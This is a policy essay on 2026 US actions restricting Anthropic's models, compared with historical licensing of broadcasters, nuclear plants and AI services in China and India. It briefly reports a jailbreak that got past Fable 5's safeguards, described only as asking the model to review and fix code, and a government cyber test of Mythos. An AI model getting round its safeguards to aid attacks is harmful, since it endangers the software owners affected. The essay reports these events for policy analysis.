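On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk". The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that officials normally reserve this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries. It also cites a CNBC report that the Pentagon used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. The 180-day period may explain this continued use, but it is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's finding that the danger required immediate action.

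The Pentagon made its designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She held that the law in her case, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", did not cover a supplier that openly enforced the terms of its contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

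On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on the other designation, by two votes to one. The law behind that designation covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, whatever its motive. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also rejected the free speech claim, because it accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views.

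Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being named a national security threat. Her concern matters beyond military contracts because, if training a model to refuse a task counts as manipulating it, officials could treat almost any safety restriction as a security risk.

The government needed to win only one of the two cases to keep Claude out of Pentagon work. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it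 has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The designation limits what the Pentagon and its contractors may use, but it never stopped Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. It is important evidence about the export controls that followed because it led a court to examine how officials felt about the company.

### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers found them.

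Independent tests supported the concern. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates models, tested the April version of Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no staff watching for intruders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-defended company. Within weeks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few attempts.

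Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and its main public voice against Anthropic, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" from the contract dispute. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The NSA director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

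Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model it was still developing would be covered. The test is classified, so a developer cannot work this out for itself. The developer could then give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would choose together. The public might therefore have to wait longer than 30 days.

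The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. But this promise covers only that section, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. It therefore left the Commerce Department free to impose a licence under export law, which the department did ten days later.

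### The export controls of June

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a weaker version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic had just released to the public with safeguards against misuse. Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence from the Commerce Department, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

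The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Although it concerned exports and did not mention American users, it in effect recalled both models from the American market. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable them for every customer to be sure of complying.

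#### The stated reasons

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick told Anthropic that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave no details of how they might do so. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks before it acted.

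These accounts are compatible, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak too. The disagreement is over how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic replied that the method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that in the demonstration it reviewed, the model had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. The company claimed that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same without a jailbreak. It added that no developer could yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying this standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models.

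Anthropic had an interest in minimising the problem, but its claim was specific enough that the government could have answered it by publishing the test or having an independent laboratory repeat it. The British results for GPT-5.5 make the claim more plausible, though they concern the April version of Mythos, not the two models that Commerce restricted.

Michael later gave another account, telling The Information, a technology news site, that the government imposed the controls two hours after Anthropic refused to withdraw a model that officials believed had been compromised. According to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026), nobody has independently confirmed this. If Michael is right, the government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and used export law when it refused.

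#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department can send one without public notice or comment. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the use of export controls on AI models, and on access to them, as unprecedented.

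Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from a fixed list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order applied to foreign nationals from every country, so it would have covered a Canadian nurse in Ohio on a work visa. He also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under the export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether this rule covers Fable, since a user types a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and has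 explained that technology is not released merely because someone could access it.

Commerce could reply that foreign companies use this kind of access to distil American models, a real risk that Anthropic has often complained about. But the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct its source code. Distillation is similarly indirect. Commerce had a much better legal case for stopping Anthropic's foreign employees from handling the weights, because the weights are the technology itself.

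Lawyers disagreed about how weak the order was. An analysis in Lawfare found the legal framework at least "facially plausible", unlike the supply chain designation. Gizmodo reported that Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce adviser, thought Lutnick had drafted the letter so badly that it might not restrict access through a chatbot. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never rule on the order.

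Anthropic complied within hours and then negotiated with the government every day instead of waiting for a court. Because most export control decisions are exempt from the usual judicial review, this was probably the fastest way to restore its products, even if the order was unlawful. A legally unsound power can still be effective if a company doesn't have time to challenge it.

#### How the controls ended

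On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what that meant, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the approved organisations were all American, and mainly big companies and agencies. Cyber defenders in allied countries therefore still had no access, and it seems universities didn't either.

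Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Anthropic had first agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. He may have meant only that the model was secure, but the word could also cover much more, including how the model answers questions, and there was no published standard to settle which he meant.

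The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. This objection applies better to open-weight models than to Fable 5, which ran on servers that Anthropic could control. The government only had to persuade Anthropic to turn it off, and Anthropic did so that evening.

### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5. The company had shown the government its plans and the model's capabilities in advance. At the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Altman called this "bad news" because OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad release.

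The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, quotes these statements in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and argues that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. It calls the June order an implicit threat to every future frontier model. That is an inference, as nobody has published a threat to OpenAI. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, because it shared the government's concerns or wanted to keep the government as a customer.

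The inference became stronger in the autumn. Michael vowed to use export controls and other executive powers if AI companies did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. He was describing future policy, not the June talks with OpenAI. But a company that receives a voluntary request from this government now knows that officials may use these powers if it refuses.

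### From the August framework to December

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, when Adam Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who was allowed to read it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces represent one critic's view.

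Keeping the cyber test secret is reasonable, because a detailed threshold could help developers train models to score just below it. But that doesn't justify hiding who makes the decision, how long it may take or how officials choose trusted partners, because rivals and universities need to know these rules to ask for equal treatment under them.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not require government approval before a release. Officials might still cite these promises against a company that signed and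 later fell out with the president.

An executive order issued the same day directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in certain official documents. CAISI was also renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026).

In September, Trump promised to create an "AI Force" that would not "in any way hinder or stifle" the industry (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). The resulting Super Intelligence Force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But in October it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

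The Force's leaders do have legal powers in their other jobs. Michael, its vice chair, has them at the Pentagon, for example, and Andrew Ferguson has them at the FTC. Michael has said he expects to treat Anthropic fairly, like every other laboratory, but he was still defending the company's designation on television on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading. Anthropic could reasonably question whether he can treat it fairly while defending the designation.

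The Justice Department set up its own task force to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and to serve as the department's main contact with the Super Intelligence Force. If the task force asks, prosecutors must notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. The task force's practical effect is still unknown, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Coordination could make prosecutors more consistent, but it also gives officials close to the president a chance to influence which AI companies the department prosecutes or sues.

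On 4 November Michael promised that the government would list "in the next week or two" all the laws that already apply to AI laboratories. He wanted to build public confidence, and warned that otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that killed the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He had earlier called existing law "more than sufficient". The government appears not to have published the list by early December. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' AI compliance programmes, but the guidance creates no new criminal law, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026).

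The missing list matters more than most late documents because, if existing law lets the government hold back a model, officials should be able to name the statute and the conditions for using it. The June letter suggests they would find this difficult.

### Whether this was de facto licensing

In de facto licensing, firms wait for government approval although no statute requires it. OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 is a good example. The company had a finished model and wanted to sell it, but the government asked it to hold back, and the broad launch followed government approval. Anthropic's case differs slightly because Commerce imposed an actual licence requirement under an existing statute, though that requirement may not have been lawful.

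Critics with quite different politics have reached similar conclusions. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025 and is wary of heavy regulation, has described an informal licensing regime. Axios called the June order an "ad hoc regulatory regime". But *United States*, Tam's summary from late November, still describes the administration's approach as largely voluntary and led by industry.

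Both descriptions can be accurate. The framework is legally voluntary, so OpenAI could have refused. Whether it is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the only evidence so far comes from Anthropic. There are also few cases from which to infer a system. Altman's praise in September for the government's review of OpenAI's Astra model suggests that the practice continued, but it is unclear whether Google, Meta and xAI have also waited.

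An informal system can be harder to challenge than a licence. Because OpenAI agreed to a request, it had no refusal to appeal, and officials had no deadline to meet. Senator Warner's bill would make early access compulsory, but it could still give the government less control over a release than this voluntary arrangement did.

The delays were short compared with the time a normal licence takes, but long for an industry in which a leading model typically keeps its lead for seven weeks. The broad launch of GPT-5.6 was delayed by 12 days, about a quarter of that time. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, more than a third of it.

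### The evidence for political gatekeeping

The two companies' experiences differed in several ways.

| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of control | Order under export law, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Timing | After Fable 5's public release | Before general release |
| Known concern | A reported jailbreak and use by foreign military intelligence | No detailed reason published |
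| Who had access at first | Nobody outside the company | A small group of trusted partners |
| Time until the government lifted the restriction | 18 days | 12 days |
| Relations with the Pentagon | In litigation over its designation | Contract for classified work |

Anthropic received harsher treatment than OpenAI. It lost a product that customers were already using, while OpenAI had to postpone one. Anthropic had spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with US officials before the launch, so a failure to consult the government does not explain the difference.

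However, there may be innocent explanations for why officials treated the two companies differently. Officials had a reported jailbreak for Fable 5 but no comparable public report about GPT-5.6. They also dealt with OpenAI second, after two weeks of seeing how much disruption an order could cause. If Anthropic did refuse to withdraw a model, a binding order was the obvious next step, whereas OpenAI agreed when asked.

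Judge Lin's ruling is the strongest evidence of hostility. She found that officials wanted to make a "public example" of Anthropic for its criticism, and they acted only three months before the export controls. But her ruling concerned the Pentagon's designation, and a different department imposed the controls. The appeals court that reviewed the parallel designation accepted that a contract dispute explained it. Her finding makes a political motive for the June order more believable but doesn't prove one.

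Several facts suggest that the administration was not simply trying to ruin a critic. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, so its warning was probably not meant to help the company's enemies. The administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it was on good terms, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic in under three weeks, when it could have kept them in place much longer. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the action over Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done something similar.

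The Center's more alarming examples are hypothetical. It imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but leaving out the Democratic National Committee, or blocking one company's model in favour of a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no public evidence that either has happened, but the framework is secret, so outsiders would struggle to find out.

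The commitments that Commerce and Anthropic have described concern security, and no document shows that officials demanded that models give favourable answers about the government. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because the full "protocols and standards" behind the June agreement are not public. Democrats will be able to demand those protocols and standards when they take control of congressional committees in January.

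On this evidence, the June controls probably began with a sincere security concern, and the government used a tool that was poorly suited to it. Officials' hostility towards Anthropic may have made them quicker to act or slower to accept its explanations. Such mixed motives are more likely than a deliberate plot and much harder to prove. The documents show that the administration could keep a frontier model off the market without publishing a standard or its evidence, but not that it used this power for political advantage.

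### Release and access, but not training

None of these measures required permission to train a model. Anthropic and OpenAI could keep building new models throughout the summer, and the executive order lets developers voluntarily consult the government about a model under development. Critics who call the arrangement a licensing system are describing control over release and access.

The export order also restricted work inside Anthropic by barring its foreign employees from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Commerce let them use Mythos 5 again after two weeks. A longer ban could slow work on a company's next model, since researchers use existing models to write code and run experiments. It would be worse for a university laboratory, where many of the doctoral students doing that work are on visas.

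## How governments have used licences over the press, broadcasting, nuclear power and AI

The American controls on AI models in 2026 lasted only weeks, and much of the evidence about them is still secret. Governments have licensed printers, broadcasters and nuclear plants for much longer, and the records of some of those cases include tapes, court judgments and an apology.

England's Printing Act of 1662 required a licence for almost everything in print. The next year the government put Roger L'Estrange, a royalist pamphleteer, in charge of policing the press and gave him the sole right to publish news, which he held for about two years.

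The system ended in 1695, when the Act was due to expire and the House of Commons declined to renew it. Members' stated objections were mostly practical, such as the printing guild's monopoly and the delays to imported books. London had several new newspapers within months, though the government could still prosecute a publisher after publication.

### The Washington Post's television stations

Every American radio and television station needs a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which renews it if the station has served the "public interest". The Communications Act of 1934 does not define that phrase, but it forbids the FCC from censoring programmes.

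In the early 1970s a television licence lasted three years, and anyone could apply to take it over when it expired. Owners had reason to fear such challenges. The FCC had given a Boston newspaper's television licence to a rival applicant in 1969, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in November 1970, according to a White House file, *Briefing Book on Broadcast License Renewal, 1971-1974*.

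On 15 September 1972, as the Washington Post investigated the Watergate burglary, President Nixon told aides that the newspaper would have "damnable, damnable problems" when its television licences came up for renewal. A few months later, rival groups applied for the licences of the Post's stations in Jacksonville and Miami. One of the challengers in Jacksonville was George Champion Jr, who had been finance chairman of Nixon's campaign in Florida, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker.

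Poynter's *A Rememberance of Courage* points out that Florida had about 30 television stations and these were the only two that anyone challenged. The chance of picking exactly those two at random would have been one in 435, though challengers don't choose at random and might have wanted the most valuable stations. But the tape makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, because it proves that Nixon wanted to use the renewals against the Post. It doesn't prove that he organised the challenges.

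The FCC renewed both licences, and the newspaper went on investigating him. But Katharine Graham, who ran the company, later wrote that defending the licences against the challenges took two and a half years and cost well over $1 million, and that the company's share price fell by more than half. Other American shares also fell sharply in that period, so the challenges explain only part of that loss.

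The administration also offered broadcasters a reward. In December 1972 Clay Whitehead, director of the White House's telecommunications office, warned local stations that they would have to answer for bias in the network news they carried when their licences came up for renewal. At the same time he proposed a bill to make licences last longer and protect stations from challenges. The Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973) sent the bill to Congress the following March, but it was never enacted.

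Protecting stations from challenges also limits competition. When the FCC tried in 1970 to spare stations with good records from competing applications, a House subcommittee objected that this would grant licences in perpetuity. Congress abolished competing applications in 1996, which removed the method the Post's challengers had used but also made it much harder for a newcomer to replace an established station. An AI law that made renewal nearly automatic would likewise protect licence holders from political pressure but reduce competition.

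President Kennedy, like Nixon, thought of the FCC as a weapon. According to the Press Freedom Tracker, he was furious about a television report and told the FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, to "do something about it". Minow did nothing, and Kennedy dropped the matter. William Ray, who ran the FCC's complaints division for 17 years, examined its licensing and disciplinary decisions in *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (1990) and described them as driven by politics under both parties.

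### The FCC and ABC, 2025–2026

The FCC has pressured broadcasters far more openly since 2025. That September its chairman, Brendan Carr, objected to ABC late-night host Jimmy Kimmel's monologue about the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. "We can do this the easy way or the hard way," Carr said on a podcast. ABC suspended the show the same day and brought it back within a week. The FCC had made no decision, so there was nothing to appeal.

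Companies that wanted to merge were easier to influence, because the FCC has to approve the transfer of their licences. In July 2025 Paramount, which owned CBS, paid $16 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the editing of a CBS interview. Three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's sale to Skydance, which had promised to appoint someone to review complaints of bias at CBS. Paramount said the settlement was unrelated to the sale. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) lists Paramount, Verizon, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T among the companies that gave up diversity programmes to get mergers approved.

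In April 2026 Kimmel joked that the first lady, Melania Trump, had "the glow of an expectant widow". President Trump called for ABC to fire him. The next day the FCC ordered the eight stations ABC owns to apply early to renew their licences, which were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. One of the stations said in a letter that the FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than 50 years (TV Tech, *ABC Blasts FCC Early Station Renewal Demand as 'Unconstitutional Retaliation'*). ABC (2026) complained in its lawsuit that the stations had 30 days to prepare applications that ordinarily take months.

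Anna Gomez was then the only Democrat among the FCC's three members (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*). She objected to the order but apparently had no vote on it, because the FCC's Media Bureau, a staff office, issued it. A law that puts a commission in charge of AI licences should therefore specify which decisions its staff may take alone, so that the chairman cannot avoid a vote and a dissent by leaving a decision to them.

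The FCC denied punishing ABC. It said it had been investigating possible employment discrimination at the network since 2025, that ABC's answers had been inadequate, and that FCC rules allow an early renewal where it is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". Justice Department lawyers argued that removing this power would harm the public, according to Kunzelman and Bedayn, in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC*. An agency needs some way to deal with a company that withholds documents. But ABC said it had already handed over more than 11,000 pages without complaint, and the discrimination inquiry doesn't explain why the order came the day after Trump's outburst.

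ABC changed its programmes while it waited. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that *The View*, a daytime talk show, stopped hosting candidates in the months before the November elections. Kimmel's interview with James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, was shown on YouTube instead of television. ABC's lawyers said it made these decisions under pressure. The FCC had separately warned talk shows to give rival candidates equal time, a rule that had not historically applied to them.

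On 25 November federal judge Loren AliKhan ordered the FCC to stop the early review while ABC's lawsuit continues. She found that ABC would probably succeed in showing retaliation. She counted 11 times Trump had called for ABC to lose its licences, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". She also rejected the FCC's argument that a court had to wait until the agency refused a renewal, because the threat of losing a licence was enough to make a broadcaster of ordinary courage hold back. The FCC says the ruling is wrong and that it expects to win the case.

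The injunction came almost seven months after the FCC's order and three weeks after the elections, too late to restore the missing interviews. It also covers only the early renewals. CBS News' *Judge temporarily blocks FCC from reviewing ABC's licenses* reports that the judge refused ABC's request to forbid any formal or informal threat meant to change its programmes. ABC had not specified what those future threats might be. A remark like the one that took Kimmel off the air in 2025 would be just as hard to prevent today.

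Gomez called the FCC a "paper tiger" whose threats fail when someone challenges them in court. That may be true for ABC, whose parent company, Disney, can afford years of litigation, but it is less true for a company that needs a merger approved quickly.

### Klubrádió

Hungary took a radio station off the air under a rule that left its regulator no discretion. Klubrádió, a Budapest station critical of Viktor Orbán's government, had a seven-year contract for its frequency, with an option to renew for five more. In September 2020 the Media Council, the state broadcasting regulator, refused the renewal because the station had twice broken a duty to send monthly reports on its broadcasting quotas. Courthouse News notes that Klubrádió had already paid fines for the breaches, and that critics thought Orbán's allies had filled the council with loyalists.

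Hungary's supreme court upheld the refusal to renew Klubrádió's licence because Hungarian law automatically ruled out renewal after a repeated breach, however small (Sorbán, 2026, *Court of Justice of the European Union*). Precise rules may not be enough to prevent abuse. This rule was objective and easy to check, but it had almost nothing to do with whether Klubrádió was fit to broadcast. Most organisations eventually file a form late, and an authority can choose whose forms to examine.

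The Media Council then put the frequency out to tender and found Klubrádió's bid invalid, this time using considerable discretion. It cited errors in the programme schedule and the station's negative net worth, although the tender conditions had not mentioned net worth. Klubrádió lost its frequency in February 2021 and continued online, while the frequency went to Spirit FM, part of church leader Sándor Németh's media group, according to Népszava's *A Klubrádió az öt éve elvett frekvenciája visszaadását várja el a Tisza-kormánytól*.

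The European Commission took Hungary to the EU's highest court, which ruled on 26 February 2026 that the country had broken EU law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Failure of a Member State to fulfil its obligations* (2026), the judges found that Hungary had infringed freedom of expression and that both the automatic refusal and the rejection of the bid were disproportionate. They also found that the council had decided on the renewal long after a six-week deadline and had run the tender too late for a decision before the old contract expired. Verfassungsblog's *The Frequencies of Freedom* (2026) stresses that the court considered how these measures could silence the station, and did not accept formal compliance with Hungarian law as a defence.

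Klubrádió had been off the air for five years by then, and the judgment did not return its frequency. Orbán lost power in the April 2026 election. *Polyák Gábor bocsánatot kért a Klubrádiótól* (444, 2026) reports that in October the Media Council's new chairman, Gábor Polyák, apologised to the station and promised a tender that it could enter. Klubrádió's chairman, András Arató, replied that the station should get a frequency, not a chance to compete for one. He argued that if it lost a fair tender, Hungary would never have carried out the judgment. *Három budapesti rádiós frekvenciára írnak ki pályázatot* (Szántó, 2026) reports that the regulator was preparing to offer three Budapest frequencies in November.

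The station survived because of donations from its listeners, who had recently given more than 242 million forints (over €600,000) to fund its next six months. A developer that lost its licence to train could hardly raise the cost of a frontier model from donations. The station could also move to the internet, where it didn't need a licence, but the developer would have no similar alternative.

### AI services in China and India

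China already requires approval to offer AI to the public, but not to train it. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and file their model with the authorities before offering a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This filing works as a licence because officials test the model and can refuse the filing.

The rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to subvert the state. A technical standard from early 2024 sets tests for compliance. The developer prepares at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it is supposed to answer, so a developer can't pass by making the model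 refuse every sensitive question.

These tests are published and have numerical pass marks, as a drafter trying to limit officials' discretion would want. They constrain the official who handles an application but do not limit political control, because they measure political content. An American law with equally precise pass marks for "balance" or "national values" could be just as dangerous.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, had accepted 748 services by the end of 2025, up from 302 a year earlier. It does not publish a comparable list of refusals. The large number of approvals shows that a government can control the output of models while letting many companies compete. The rules exempt universities and companies that develop models without offering them to the Chinese public, so researchers are freer than they would be under a licence to train.

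A Chinese official who blocks a model for criticising the Communist Party is applying the law as lawmakers intended, so it would be slightly misleading to call this misuse. No independent court can overturn the rules, and developers have a strong incentive to remove sensitive answers before applying for approval.

India asked platforms to get a licence for some AI models, then dropped the request within two weeks. In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and a minister said the company had broken Indian law. On 1 March, seven weeks before a general election, the technology ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. It also told them not to let their models threaten the integrity of elections.

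The advisory did not define "untested" or "unreliable", name an official to apply to or set a deadline for answers. Every AI model is unreliable to some degree, so the government could have applied the advisory to almost anyone. It was also unclear whether an advisory could bind companies. Start-up founders and investors protested, and the minister said three days later that it was aimed at large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced it with a version that no longer required permission but kept a duty to label unreliable models.

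Nobody seems to have applied for permission in those two weeks, so there is no record of how officials would have used the power. The protests worked quickly partly because the demand was so broad that it united the industry. A requirement covering only one or two unpopular companies might have lasted longer.

### Nuclear power

Supporters of AI licensing usually prefer to compare it with nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has five seats, licenses American reactors. It must by law ensure "adequate protection" of the public. That standard is about as vague as the FCC's, but detailed technical rules and published guidance set out what an applicant has to show.

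Outright refusals are rare, and those on record seem to have been made for technical reasons. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to let Commonwealth Edison operate its nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois, because the board had no confidence in the company's checks on its contractors. It was the first refusal of its kind. An appeal board reopened the case, the company produced more evidence, and the plant was running about a year later. In January 2022 the NRC rejected an application from Oklo, a start-up whose chairman was then Sam Altman, because the application lacked information about possible accidents. Oklo had waited 22 months for the decision but was free to apply again.

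Applicants for nuclear licences have suffered more from delay and cost than from refusals. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was complete in 1986 but did not get its full licence until 1990, largely because neighbouring Massachusetts would not help to plan an evacuation. Its main owner went bankrupt in the meantime. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million preparing its design for approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High building costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of that gap, but a small company would still struggle to enter an industry where seeking approval costs so much.

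The NRC has also delayed a licensing decision for political reasons. In 2008 the Energy Department applied for a licence to bury nuclear waste under Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and Congress had given the NRC three years to decide, or four at most. President Obama and the Senate majority leader, Harry Reid of Nevada, opposed the project. In 2010 the NRC's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, a former aide to Reid, told the staff to close down the review. The agency's inspector general later found that he had acted within his authority but had not told all his fellow commissioners what he intended.

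In August 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the NRC to resume the review, ruling that a president may not ignore a law simply because he disagrees with it. By then the agency had only about $11 million left for the work. Its staff finished their safety report, but Congress provided no more money, and the NRC has never decided on the application. The agency's experts and detailed rules did not help while the chairman controlled the staff's time.

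More recently, President Trump has pushed the agency towards approving reactors. In May 2025 he ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. On 13 June he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whom he had appointed in 2020. Hanson said the president had given no cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". The Supreme Court has since made such dismissals much easier to defend in court.

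Faster decisions may be an improvement. In December 2025 the NRC finished its safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming about 18 months after accepting the application, and there is no public evidence that it ignored a danger. But a commissioner who has watched a colleague lose his job will think carefully before voting against a reactor the president wants. In AI, the same pressure could get a company friendly with the government a licence for a model that should be refused one, which would defeat the purpose of licensing just as an unfair refusal would.

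### What the cases have in common

| Case | What officials or their allies did | What ended it | How long that took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post stations | Challenged the renewals | The FCC renewed the licences | About two and a half years |
| ABC stations | Demanded early renewals | A judge's temporary order | Almost seven months |
| Klubrádió | Refused renewal, then rejected its bid | An EU court judgment, though the station did not get its frequency back | Almost five and a half years |
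| Yucca Mountain | Stopped the review | A court order to resume, though no decision followed | Almost three years |
| India's AI advisory | Demanded permission for untested models | Protests from the industry | Two weeks |

None of the court remedies would have come soon enough to preserve a frontier developer's typical seven-week lead. Only India's government backed down in time, under political pressure and before any court had ruled.

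Renewal is a convenient time for a government to put pressure on a licence holder, which by then has employees, customers and investors to protect. Shorter licences come up for renewal more often. An American reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, so nobody can credibly threaten its owner with non-renewal in the third year. The television licences that Nixon had in mind lasted only three years. The FCC showed in 2026 that even an eight-year licence offers little security if officials can bring the renewal forward.

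A vague public-interest test helps an official justify the pressure, but the Hungarian and Chinese cases show that precise rules can too. A rule protects applicants only if it measures something relevant to safety and the penalty is proportionate to the breach. Late reports from a radio station have no bearing on safety, and losing the station is too harsh a penalty for them.

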